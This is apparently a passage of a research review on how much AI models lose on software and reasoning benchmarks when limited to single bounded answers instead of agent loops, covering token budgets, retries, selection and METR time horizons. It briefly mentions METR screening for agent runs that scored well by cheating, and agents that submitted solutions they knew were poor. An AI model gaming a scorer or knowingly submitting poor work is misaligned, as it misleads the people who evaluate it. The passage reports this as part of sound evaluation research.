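To measure how much each explanation contributes, researchers could train one copy of a base model on single patches and another in agent loops at the same cost, then test both copies in both set-ups. No published study appears to have done this on SWE-bench. *daVinci-Dev* compares pipeline-style and agent-style training, but tests the models only as agents. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses equal amounts of single-turn and multi-turn data, but for tool calling and with only about 700 examples of each. The multi-turn examples made the model worse at multi-turn tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence about training at scale.

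The most informative version of this experiment would put every relevant file in the prompt. If the copy trained on single patches then came close to the copy trained in loops, too little training on single answers would explain most of the performance that models now lose on such tasks by answering in one step. If a large gap remained after much more training, execution feedback would be the more likely cause.

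## Experiments that vary the number of steps, tokens and attempts

Researchers can also vary how many steps, tokens or attempts a model gets on each task without changing its training. If success rises with the limit, the extra work helps on those tasks. These experiments are good evidence of what a longer loop adds, but weaker evidence of what a model loses with no loop at all, because even the run with the lowest limit is usually an agent run.

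### Limits on steps

Wang and colleagues tested their SWE-Dev models in OpenHands with limits of 30 to 75 rounds, where a round is one action and its result. SWE-Dev-32B resolved 34.0% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 30 rounds and 36.6% with a limit of 75, a difference of 13 issues. Most of the gain came between 30 and 45 rounds, and the smaller 7B model gained less.

This curve may be flat partly because the models were trained on agent runs with a limit of 30 rounds, so they had seen few examples of how to use a longer run. The experiment also did not test any limit below 30 rounds, and an agent can do most of the work on a small bug in that many.

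Tighter limits have much larger effects. In the Django experiment by Shibaev and colleagues, SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 24 points lower with a limit of 10 steps than with a limit of 75, probably because it often ran out of steps before submitting.

### Limits on tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has run the broadest experiment on token budgets. It tested three versions of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 on five benchmarks (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The models could run commands and Python code on SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of expert-level questions from many fields, or on HealthBench, where a grading model scores medical advice against physicians'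 criteria.

Each model ran ten times on each task. In five of those runs, it received feedback after every submission on whether the answer was right, and in the other five it did not. It could keep submitting until it ran out of tokens or gave the same answer three times in a row. When its history grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older turns with a summary.

The researchers gave every run the largest budget and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer, rather than repeating the runs at each budget. A run that succeeded after four million tokens therefore counts as a failure at a budget of one million and a success at five million. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the largest that other evaluators typically allow to the largest in this experiment.

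| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small because evaluators already allow long runs there, but they are larger when the starting budget is smaller. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. The summary doesn't specify whether its percentages are relative increases or percentage points. They must be relative increases, because it gives a gain of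 about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between one and five million tokens, while the whole gain from 64,000 to five million was only 11.9 points. The models averaged about 66% on the two software benchmarks at the largest budgets, so a 25% increase would be a rise of about 13 points, from 53% to 66%.

An agent's token use grows faster than its number of steps, because it rereads a longer history at every turn. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that a limit of 50 turns on SWE-bench Pro corresponds to about 473,000 tokens and a limit of 250 turns to about 16 million, or 34 times as many tokens for five times the turns.

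On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, the most reasoning they could do in a single call. This fits the prediction that self-contained tasks need little looping, because a medical question contains most of the information the model will get about the case, and without tools another turn adds no new facts. However, McFadyen and colleagues caution that the scaffold or the grading might have hidden an improvement.

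Models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam either, but their scores kept rising. Much of that rise came from telling them when they were wrong. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points to their first-submission score with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-bench Pro the difference was much smaller, with gains of 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. Software agents probably depend less on this feedback because they can find many of their own mistakes by running code.

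Newer models generally started to succeed at smaller budgets and also reached higher scores at large ones. On Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, each tenfold increase in tokens raised their scores by more than it raised those of older models. A tight budget can therefore lower a newer model's score less than an older model's on easy tasks, but more on hard ones. AISI also reports that the number of tokens agents need rises roughly in proportion to the time a task takes a skilled person.

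### Why a short run is not a single answer

The low end of such a curve may understate how well a model would score if told to work within that budget. An agent given a budget of millions of tokens spends the first ones opening files and trying things out. If a researcher stops it after 50,000 tokens, it may not have written a patch, whereas the same model would have written one if told to answer at once. McFadyen and colleagues applied the smaller budgets after the runs had finished, so the models could not plan for them.

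When given the right files, GPT-6-Astra lost only nine points on SWE-GPU-Bench by answering once instead of working in repeated steps. A curve of agents' scores at different token budgets would wrongly suggest a huge loss, because single answers used about 47,000 tokens and few agents would have finished by that point.

Success within a small budget can also overstate how well a model would do in a single reply, because the agent may have looked up a file and run a test, which a single reply doesn't allow. A fair measurement needs separate runs in which the model is told it has one reply and starts with the same information as the agent. Zhu and colleagues came closer by including the turn limit in the prompt, but most of their limits allowed several submissions.

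### One long attempt or ten short ones

A designer can use a fixed number of tokens for one long attempt (serial compute) or split them among independent attempts (parallel compute). McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt that could use all the tokens with ten attempts that could each use a tenth of them. The success rates are averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Tokens per short attempt | One long attempt | At least one of ten short attempts | Difference in points |
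|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 3 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 500,000 | 41.7% | 60.6% | 18.9 |
| HealthBench | 1 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 28.3 |

The figures for ten attempts are pass@10, so they assume a perfect selector. On SWE-bench Pro, a real selector would have to find a correct patch for 96% of the tasks that had one to match the long attempt. The selector in Agentless did so for 76% of such tasks on SWE-bench Lite. On Humanity's Last Exam, a selector would need to be right only 69% of the time, so parallel attempts have a much better chance of beating the long attempt.

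McFadyen and colleagues made the short attempts by cutting the long agent runs off after a tenth of the budget, so the short attempts are agent runs too. Their limit of three million tokens is almost three times what Claude Opus 5 used per task on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison therefore shows how best to divide work among loops. It doesn't test a bounded answer, which might do much worse than any of these runs.

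Long attempts were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they often left tokens unused. On SWE-bench Pro, 92% of the runs without correctness feedback ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and 8% used up the token budget. Forcing a model to start again makes it use more of the budget.

Even so, the single attempt did better on the software and mathematics tasks at most budgets. On SWE-bench Pro, even with a perfect selector, ten short attempts overtook it only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens, or two to three million per attempt. On Terminal-Bench, they overtook it at a total of five to ten million. This is good evidence that these tasks need a long series of steps that build on each other. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, ten attempts were better at a total of only about 219,000 tokens.

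The HealthBench gain is probably overstated. The grading model's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale where a perfect answer scores 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because the grader scored answers too high about as often as too low. Errors like these do cancel out in an average, but taking the highest of ten grades favours answers that the grader overrated. Humanity's Last Exam does not have this problem, since the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check against stronger models.

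Newer models gained less from starting again. On twelve FrontierMath problems, which are too few to rely on, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt. *WybeCoder* (2026) found a similar trade-off between more turns and more attempts when models write programs and prove them correct. The best balance between the two depended on the total budget, and perhaps on how developers had trained the model.

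### Repairing a failed answer or starting again

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured how coverage, also called pass@k, changed as they drew more samples from a model. According to *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), coverage kept rising while the results of majority voting and of models trained to score answers levelled off. The additional samples included correct answers that these methods did not pick out.

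A model can also try to repair a failed program after seeing the error, which is a small version of an agent loop. This gives the model both another attempt and new information, so testing whether the information helps requires comparing repair with an equal number of fresh attempts. Olausson and colleagues made this comparison in 2023 and found that repair was often no better. GPT-4 benefited from repair, but weaker models such as GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse.

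*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested the parts of a retry in more detail. Three small Qwen2.5-Coder models wrote short Python functions for 378 problems, with up to eight retries after a failure. Some retries started from the original prompt alone. Others added the failed program along with a note that it was wrong, the actual test output, or the test output and an instruction to diagnose the mistake first. The table shows the share of problems solved.

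| Model | First attempt only | Fresh attempts | Failed program shown | Program and test output | Diagnosis as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

Repair with test output seems to add 12 points for the smallest model when compared with no retries, but it scores six points lower than fresh attempts. Showing the test output made no measurable difference beyond telling models that the program was wrong. Models that saw their failed program wrote an almost identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, while those starting fresh did so in 2% to 14%. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a failed attempt also made later solutions worse.

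The harm shrank as the models' first attempts improved, and at 7B the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder, followed the same trend. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models, most of them larger, and found that up to four rounds of repair raised scores by 5 to 17 points on HumanEval and by 16 to 30 on MBPP, a similar set of easy problems. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. These gains are measured against a single attempt, so they include any improvement that would have come from trying again. In a separate comparison in the same study, repair had a larger advantage over fresh samples for more capable models.

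The models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name but only about 45% of those where the program ran and gave the wrong result. An undefined name is easy to fix once an error message identifies it, but to correct a wrong result the model has to work out where its reasoning failed, and it may make the same mistake again.

Both studies use short functions whose prompts describe nearly everything the model needs. Test output can be much more informative in a large project, where an error may reveal how an unfamiliar library behaves. The results therefore give reason to doubt that feedback always helps, but they don't show that fresh attempts would beat repair on SWE-bench.

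### Choosing among parallel answers

The study by Yang and colleagues, from October 2026, shows how much the score from several attempts depends on the method of choosing among them. Five inexpensive reasoning models each worked on 100 competition programming problems, first with one direct attempt and then with three attempts from which the same model chose one. The direct attempt was not strictly a bounded answer, because the model could run its program on the examples supplied with the problem. The researchers scored the programs on hidden tests, then applied other selection rules to the same three programs.

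| Method | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 419 |
| Three attempts, chosen by the model | 376 |
| The same, but keeping the first program if the model makes no choice | 437 |
| The same three attempts, chosen by the supplied examples | 453 |
| At least one of the three is correct | 457 |

Making three attempts and having a model choose among them did worse than making one attempt, mainly because the model often failed to return a usable choice. Choosing by running the supplied examples found a correct program for all but four of the problems where an attempt had produced one, and it cost 12% to 49% less because it didn't need a model to judge. These examples are much more reliable than the tests that Agentless has to write from a bug report.

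Mathematics problems have no such tests. On these problems, using the judge, with the same rule for missing choices, gave 186 correct answers from 292 sets of three, compared with 182 for a majority vote. The difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also let models criticise and revise an answer. If the first answer is right with probability p, revision repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share d of the right ones, the success rate changes by:

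(1 − p)r − pd

If revision repairs 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, it helps only when fewer than two thirds of the first answers were right. A better model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil, so revision helps it only if the rate of spoiling is lower relative to the rate of repair. In the experiment, revision changed the outcome of very few mathematics and programming problems.

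Tasks that change the outside world are harder to retry because an agent cannot simply discard a bad attempt. Yang and colleagues tested models on 160 of these tasks, such as managing data across several apps. Asking DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to review its work after every two steps lowered its successes from 78 to 55. The reviews added advice to the model's history but no new observations. Drafting several plans and carrying out one raised its successes to 82 at best. Using a stronger model helped far more, as Claude Opus 5.5 completed 148 tasks with one run per task.

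*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) comes closest to testing many bounded answers. The models wrote each program without running any code. Separate software ran visible tests on the candidate programs, submitted one that passed, and scored it with hidden tests. The table compares eight attempts by the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder with one attempt by the 32B version.

| Benchmark | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt |
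|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

With good tests, repeated sampling made up for a more than fourfold difference in model size, but it worked less well when the model had to write the tests itself. On BigCodeBench, the main problem was that these tests did not separate correct programs from incorrect ones. On LiveCodeBench, there were also many problems for which even a large number of candidates included no correct program. Galanti and colleagues suggest letting the model debug its programs and tests over several turns, which would reintroduce repeated steps.

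### Agents that share what they find

Agents working independently cannot learn from each other's attempts. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the best result from 100 separate agents with the best result from ten teams of ten, whose members could post notes in a shared forum. Each agent was based on the open model Qwen3.8-27B and worked for 12 hours. The 12 tasks were scored automatically and included writing faster graphics-processor code, producing formal proofs and developing a software exploit.

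The teams scored higher on 10 of the 12 tasks, and 27% higher on average. On a task that asked for a formal proof of a theorem in mathematical analysis, the best single agent scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team 54.8. Adding more separate agents brought diminishing gains, since 20 of them achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain from 100. On the four tasks where the researchers tried putting all 100 agents in one team, ten teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher, perhaps because large teams settle on one approach.

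A simple formula explains the trade-off. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is:

μ + σ × a(N)

Here a(N) is the expected best of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. On a machine-learning task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, single agents had a mean score of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. The teams' mean was 26.9 points higher, while increasing the number of draws from ten to 100 adds less than one standard deviation, or about 11 points for single agents. The formula correctly predicted whether teams would win on nine of the 12 tasks, and was least accurate where the scores were far from normally distributed.

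On the same task, the average team of ten agents also beat the best of ten agents working separately, by 79.0 to 69.1. Both groups worked for the same time, so the difference must come from what the team members shared. They posted which experiments had worked or failed, and others built on the results. Letting one agent work longer helped much less, raising its mean score from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. Two agents sharing notes, each working for six hours, scored 5.4 points more than one agent working for six hours. An agent can therefore benefit from the results of other agents' attempts as well as its own.

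All of these agents worked in loops and could call the scoring program as they went. The experiment shows that independent repetition is a poor substitute for shared feedback on long tasks, but it does not measure how well the same model would do with bounded answers.

### When many answers can replace a loop

The gain from extra tries depends heavily on how the chances of success are spread across tasks. If every task has a 10% chance of success per try and the tries are independent, ten tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. But a benchmark average of 10% can also come from tasks with different chances, and the gain is then different.

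| Chance of success on each task | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 65% |
| 20% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 45% |
| 100% on a tenth of the tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 10% |

More attempts do not help if the model has no chance of success on any of them, which can happen when the prompt lacks a necessary fact or the model always misunderstands a library in the same way. The SymPy bug that all 40 runs of Kimi-Dev's pipeline failed to fix may be an example. A loop can raise the chance that each attempt succeeds, whereas drawing fresh samples leaves that chance unchanged.

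The test also has to be reliable. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the program submits a random answer from those that pass. If each try has a 10% chance of being correct, ten tries give a success rate of 55%, compared with 65% for a perfect test. If the test accepts 20% of wrong answers, the rate falls to 34%. With this weaker test, only 36% of accepted answers are correct, so more tries can never raise the success rate above 36%, and a better test would help more.

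Many bounded answers can therefore replace a loop when the prompt contains the necessary facts, the model has a reasonable chance on each try, and a test can identify a correct answer. Competition programming often meets these conditions. A formal proof is even easier to check, though a model may have almost no chance of writing a long one in one attempt. Ordinary software projects often lack an adequate test, because a bug report rarely comes with a complete check of the behaviour the developers want.

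The number of single answers equivalent to one agent run depends on whether one counts all the tokens processed or only the text written. On SWE-GPU-Bench, an agent run processed as many tokens on average as 64 single answers. For GPT-6-Astra to match its agent score with 64 single answers and a perfect selector, the other 63 answers would have to solve about 18% of the tasks that the first one missed, a gain of nine points. That seems possible if the failures are partly random. But GPT-6-Astra wrote only about two and a half times as much text in an agent run as in a single answer. If rereading takes little compute, the fair comparison is with two or three answers, which would have to produce the same nine-point gain.

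## Task-horizon measurements

On the time-horizon scale, the loss from confining a model to bounded answers is the ratio of its horizon as an agent to its horizon when confined. METR has published time horizons for dozens of models, but it runs every model as an agent, so the horizons with bounded answers have to be estimated indirectly.

### How METR fits a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest 66, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password, take a person one to 30 seconds. Another 97 take from one minute to about 30 hours, and the seven RE-Bench tasks take about eight hours each. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

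METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with about five years of experience to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours. For the 29% of tasks without a usable measurement, METR relies on an expert's estimate.

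METR then launches six independent agent runs per task, each with a limit on tokens and time, and a program scores the results. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a passing threshold. Reviewers also look for runs that scored well by cheating.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the passes and failures of each agent. If p is the chance that the agent completes a task with a human time of t minutes, the curve is:

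log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A stronger agent generally has a higher α, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit gives less weight to tasks from large groups of similar ones. At 50% success the odds are one and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is:

T50 = 2^(α/β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.6. With that slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 45%. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

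Ord's half-life model predicts a steeper fall, to 25% on two-hour tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both a half-life curve and a logistic curve to results on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. The two fits gave similar horizons and nearly the same ranking of models. The paper uses the logistic curve as a convenient summary and doesn't claim that it describes how a model's reasoning breaks down on harder problems.

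### Current horizons

The table gives 50% horizons on the 228-task suite. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the others come from METR. GPT-5's earlier figure of two hours and 17 minutes came from the older suite.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
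| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen for the longest time horizons because the suite has few tasks that the best agents still fail. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

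In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimates of the doubling time ranged from about seven months for the period since 2019 to about three months for the period since 2024.

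The update also includes open-ended tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed tests of AI systems for METR's research, and METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, rated "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

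An agent gets little useful feedback on tasks that require judging research ideas, because it cannot run a program to find out whether an idea is good. Limiting a model to a single answer could therefore reduce performance less on these tasks than on programming tasks. But the reduction would be smaller only because agents also do badly, so single answers would be no more useful.

Horizons also differ greatly between benchmarks and everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the company figures as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. METR also found horizons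 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to read a screen than on software tasks. To measure how much performance a model loses when confined to a bounded answer, researchers therefore need both horizons from the same tasks. Dividing a software horizon by a bounded-answer horizon from another field would mix the effect of the loop with the difference between the fields.

### What a bounded answer could do on these tasks

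METR measured all its published software horizons using models that worked in a scaffold with tools. Ryan Greenblatt estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes when it answered without written reasoning, but this was on easy mathematics rather than software. Ruling out written reasoning is also stricter than limiting an answer's length, because an answer of limited length can still include some reasoning.

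The example tasks that Kwa and colleagues give from their suite suggest how well bounded answers might do. The table's last column is a judgment based on what each task requires, because nobody has reported results for single answers on these tasks.

| Task | Human time | Would a bounded answer be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds | Yes, because the question contains everything needed |
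| Find a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | Only if the model remembers the fact |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | Possibly, with the files in the prompt |
| Write a script that converts data, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | Possibly, with the examples in the prompt |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours | Unlikely, because the model could not measure the speed |

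Tasks that take humans under a minute already come close to testing bounded answers, since Kwa and colleagues say they require no agency. For longer tasks, the time a human needs may be a poor predictor of whether a bounded answer succeeds. A model could fail the one-minute Wikipedia task because it lacks one fact and still write the 56-minute script correctly. If such cases are common, the success rate for bounded answers will fall only slowly as tasks get longer, and the task length at which it crosses 50% will be hard to locate. Researchers would need to sort the tasks by what they require as well as by length.

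Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use. A model giving a single answer can benefit from some of the gains in reliability and reasoning, but it can't use tools or respond to error messages. The horizon for single answers has therefore probably grown more slowly than the published one, although METR's data do not show by how much.

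### Simple and elaborate loops

In February 2026, METR tested whether commercial coding agents would give longer horizons than its own plainer scaffolds, including ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain agent loop. Triframe adds several model calls before each action. One call gives advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals, and the scaffold then carries out the best one. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code can also start extra agents to search the code or plan. Both products have much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds and encourage the model to keep a to-do list.

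METR compared the task horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, it repeatedly drew random samples from the results and recalculated both horizons, a method called bootstrapping. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if the two were equal. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%, so it probably did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

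A shortage of tokens does not seem to explain the result for Claude Code, because the preliminary horizon barely changed when METR raised Claude Code's token budget from eight million to 32 million. Some of the failures came from habits that suit work with a human user. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once discovered at the last step of a plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task that allowed a limited number of queries, it used most of them in an automated script that did not print the results, so it lost the feedback from those queries.

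The test is good evidence that elaborate loops perform little better than simple ones on these tasks. It doesn't measure the effect of removing the loop, because even ReAct lets the model open files, run its code and respond to errors. Claude Code organises that work differently but gives the model the same basic access to new information.

The result is also compatible with the differences of ten percentage points or more between scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. With a β of 0.6, a rise in success from 50% to 60% lengthens the horizon by a factor of only 1.6, and METR's individual horizons have typically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. Comparisons on the same tasks are somewhat more precise, but the test could still have missed a moderate advantage for either kind of scaffold.

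### Tokens and human time

AISI's work on token budgets gives one indirect way to estimate a bounded-answer horizon. In July 2026, AISI reported how many tokens agents needed for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in practice systems. For each task, it took the lowest token count among all the models' successful runs. These minimums rose with the time a person needs for the task, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's.

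AISI describes the relation as a power law:

tokens = c × (human time)^b

Here c is a constant and the fitted exponent b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. When b is 1.0, a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens. The data vary a lot around this trend.

A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. On AISI's cyber tasks, the 80% horizon of the leading models rose from about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to finish a simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours.

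The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to improve. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in cyber horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of long runs. If this pattern held down to the length of a single answer, the horizon for bounded answers would rise even more slowly, and the ratio between the horizons for long runs and bounded answers would grow each year. Results on SWE-GPU-Bench give a reason to doubt this, since the newest OpenAI models lost less from answering only once than their predecessor did.

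### An estimate from token counts

If a bounded answer may use 100,000 tokens, including the prompt and the written reasoning, it would correspond to tasks that take a human roughly ten minutes. This estimate interpolates on logarithmic scales between the token counts for one-minute and one-hour tasks, for which AISI gives only rough sizes. Assuming 3,000 and three million tokens, the matching human time is 60^0.51, or about eight minutes. Assuming 1,000 and one million tokens instead gives 15 minutes.

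The cyber horizons give a similar result. Cutting the token budget to a twentieth shortened the leading models' horizon by a factor of seven. If the same relation held down to 100,000 tokens, their 80% horizon would be about 15 minutes, and the other model's would be about six minutes.

This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because both calculations treat a bounded answer as an agent run that stops early. The first also depends on rounded figures that do not fit AISI's power law. A thousandfold increase in tokens for a sixtyfold increase in time implies an exponent of about 1.7, well above 1.0. The table shows how much the estimate changes if the line passes through one of the two points with one of the slopes AISI reports.

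| Line used | Human time matching 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Through both points | 8 minutes |
| From 3,000 tokens at one minute, exponent 1.0 | 33 minutes |
| From 3,000 tokens at one minute, exponent 0.7 | 2.5 hours |
| From three million tokens at one hour, exponent 1.0 | 2 minutes |
| From three million tokens at one hour, exponent 0.7 | half a minute |

Agents' token totals also count text each time the model rereads it. If an agent takes 40 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the whole history is only 80,000 tokens long, but the total is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 1.64 million tokens. A run counted as using millions of tokens may therefore contain less text than a 100,000-token answer. By this reasoning, the work of an hour-long task could fit in a single answer, although some of the agent's text would be command output, which a model cannot obtain while writing one.

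Token counts can also mislead because agents often write code in one shot, as METR notes, so an agent may have a correct program early in a run and spend the rest of its tokens checking it. A bounded answer could skip the checking and still succeed, though with a greater risk of error. On SWE-GPU-Bench, single answers used about a sixty-fourth as many tokens as agent runs, but GPT-6-Astra's success rate fell only from 58% to 49%. If horizons were proportional to tokens, its horizon would have fallen by a factor of 64, and its success rate should have dropped much further.

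The estimate may also be too high, because AISI's figures describe the successful run that used the fewest tokens, while a 50% horizon requires success in half of all attempts. In addition, 100,000 tokens do not help a model that cannot get a file or measurement it needs. The ten-minute figure is best treated as an illustration of how the data could be used, and the true value might be several times smaller or larger.

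### An estimate from success rates

METR's curve allows another estimate that does not depend on tokens. Suppose that removing the loop lowers α but leaves the slope β unchanged. Then the agent's horizon is longer than the bounded answer's by a factor of:

2^(d/β)

Here d is the difference between the two log odds of success on the same tasks. The table applies this formula, with a β of 0.6, to scores from SWE-GPU-Bench and from the 2025 single-patch runs on SWE-bench Verified.

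| Model | Benchmark | Agent loop | Without the loop | Horizon shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | SWE-GPU-Bench | 58.3% | 49.2% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 72.5% | 53.0% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 72.7% | 50.2% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | SWE-GPU-Bench | 55.3% | 24.3% | 4.8 |

METR measured a horizon of 101 minutes for Claude Opus 4. Dividing that by 2.7 gives a horizon of about 38 minutes for a single patch, nearly four times the ten minutes estimated from the token counts.

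This figure is probably too high for METR's tasks. In both sets of runs without a loop, the models had help finding the code, whereas METR's tasks often require an agent to look things up, run experiments or operate a computer. The formula also assumes equal slopes, which is doubtful. GPT-5.1-Codex, for example, lost much more on changes that spanned many files, which usually take people longer. If bounded answers get worse faster as tasks get longer, their curve is steeper and their horizon could be shorter than the formula predicts.

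By this formula, with a β of 0.6, a model whose success rate on the same tasks falls from 50% to 25% has a horizon 3.6 times shorter. For the horizon to be ten times shorter, the success rate would have to fall to about 12%.

### Errors in the human times

Every time horizon is calculated from how long people take to complete tasks, and those times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to test how much this matters. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

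Much of this uncertainty would cancel out in the ratio of the agent's horizon to the bounded answer's. If every human time in the suite were double the true value, both horizons would be doubled and their ratio would still be correct. But an error that affects only long tasks would not cancel. METR has measured human times for just five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and those tasks affect an agent's horizon much more directly than a bounded answer's. If METR's experts overestimate the length of long tasks, the loss from confinement will look too large.

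The human time for a task also depends on who does it. Contractors METR hired to fix issues in its own software took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A person who already knows the code is more like a model with all the relevant files in its prompt. Contractors spend part of their time finding information, so a task can have a long human time even when the final change is easy to write.

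### Runs that succeed or fail together

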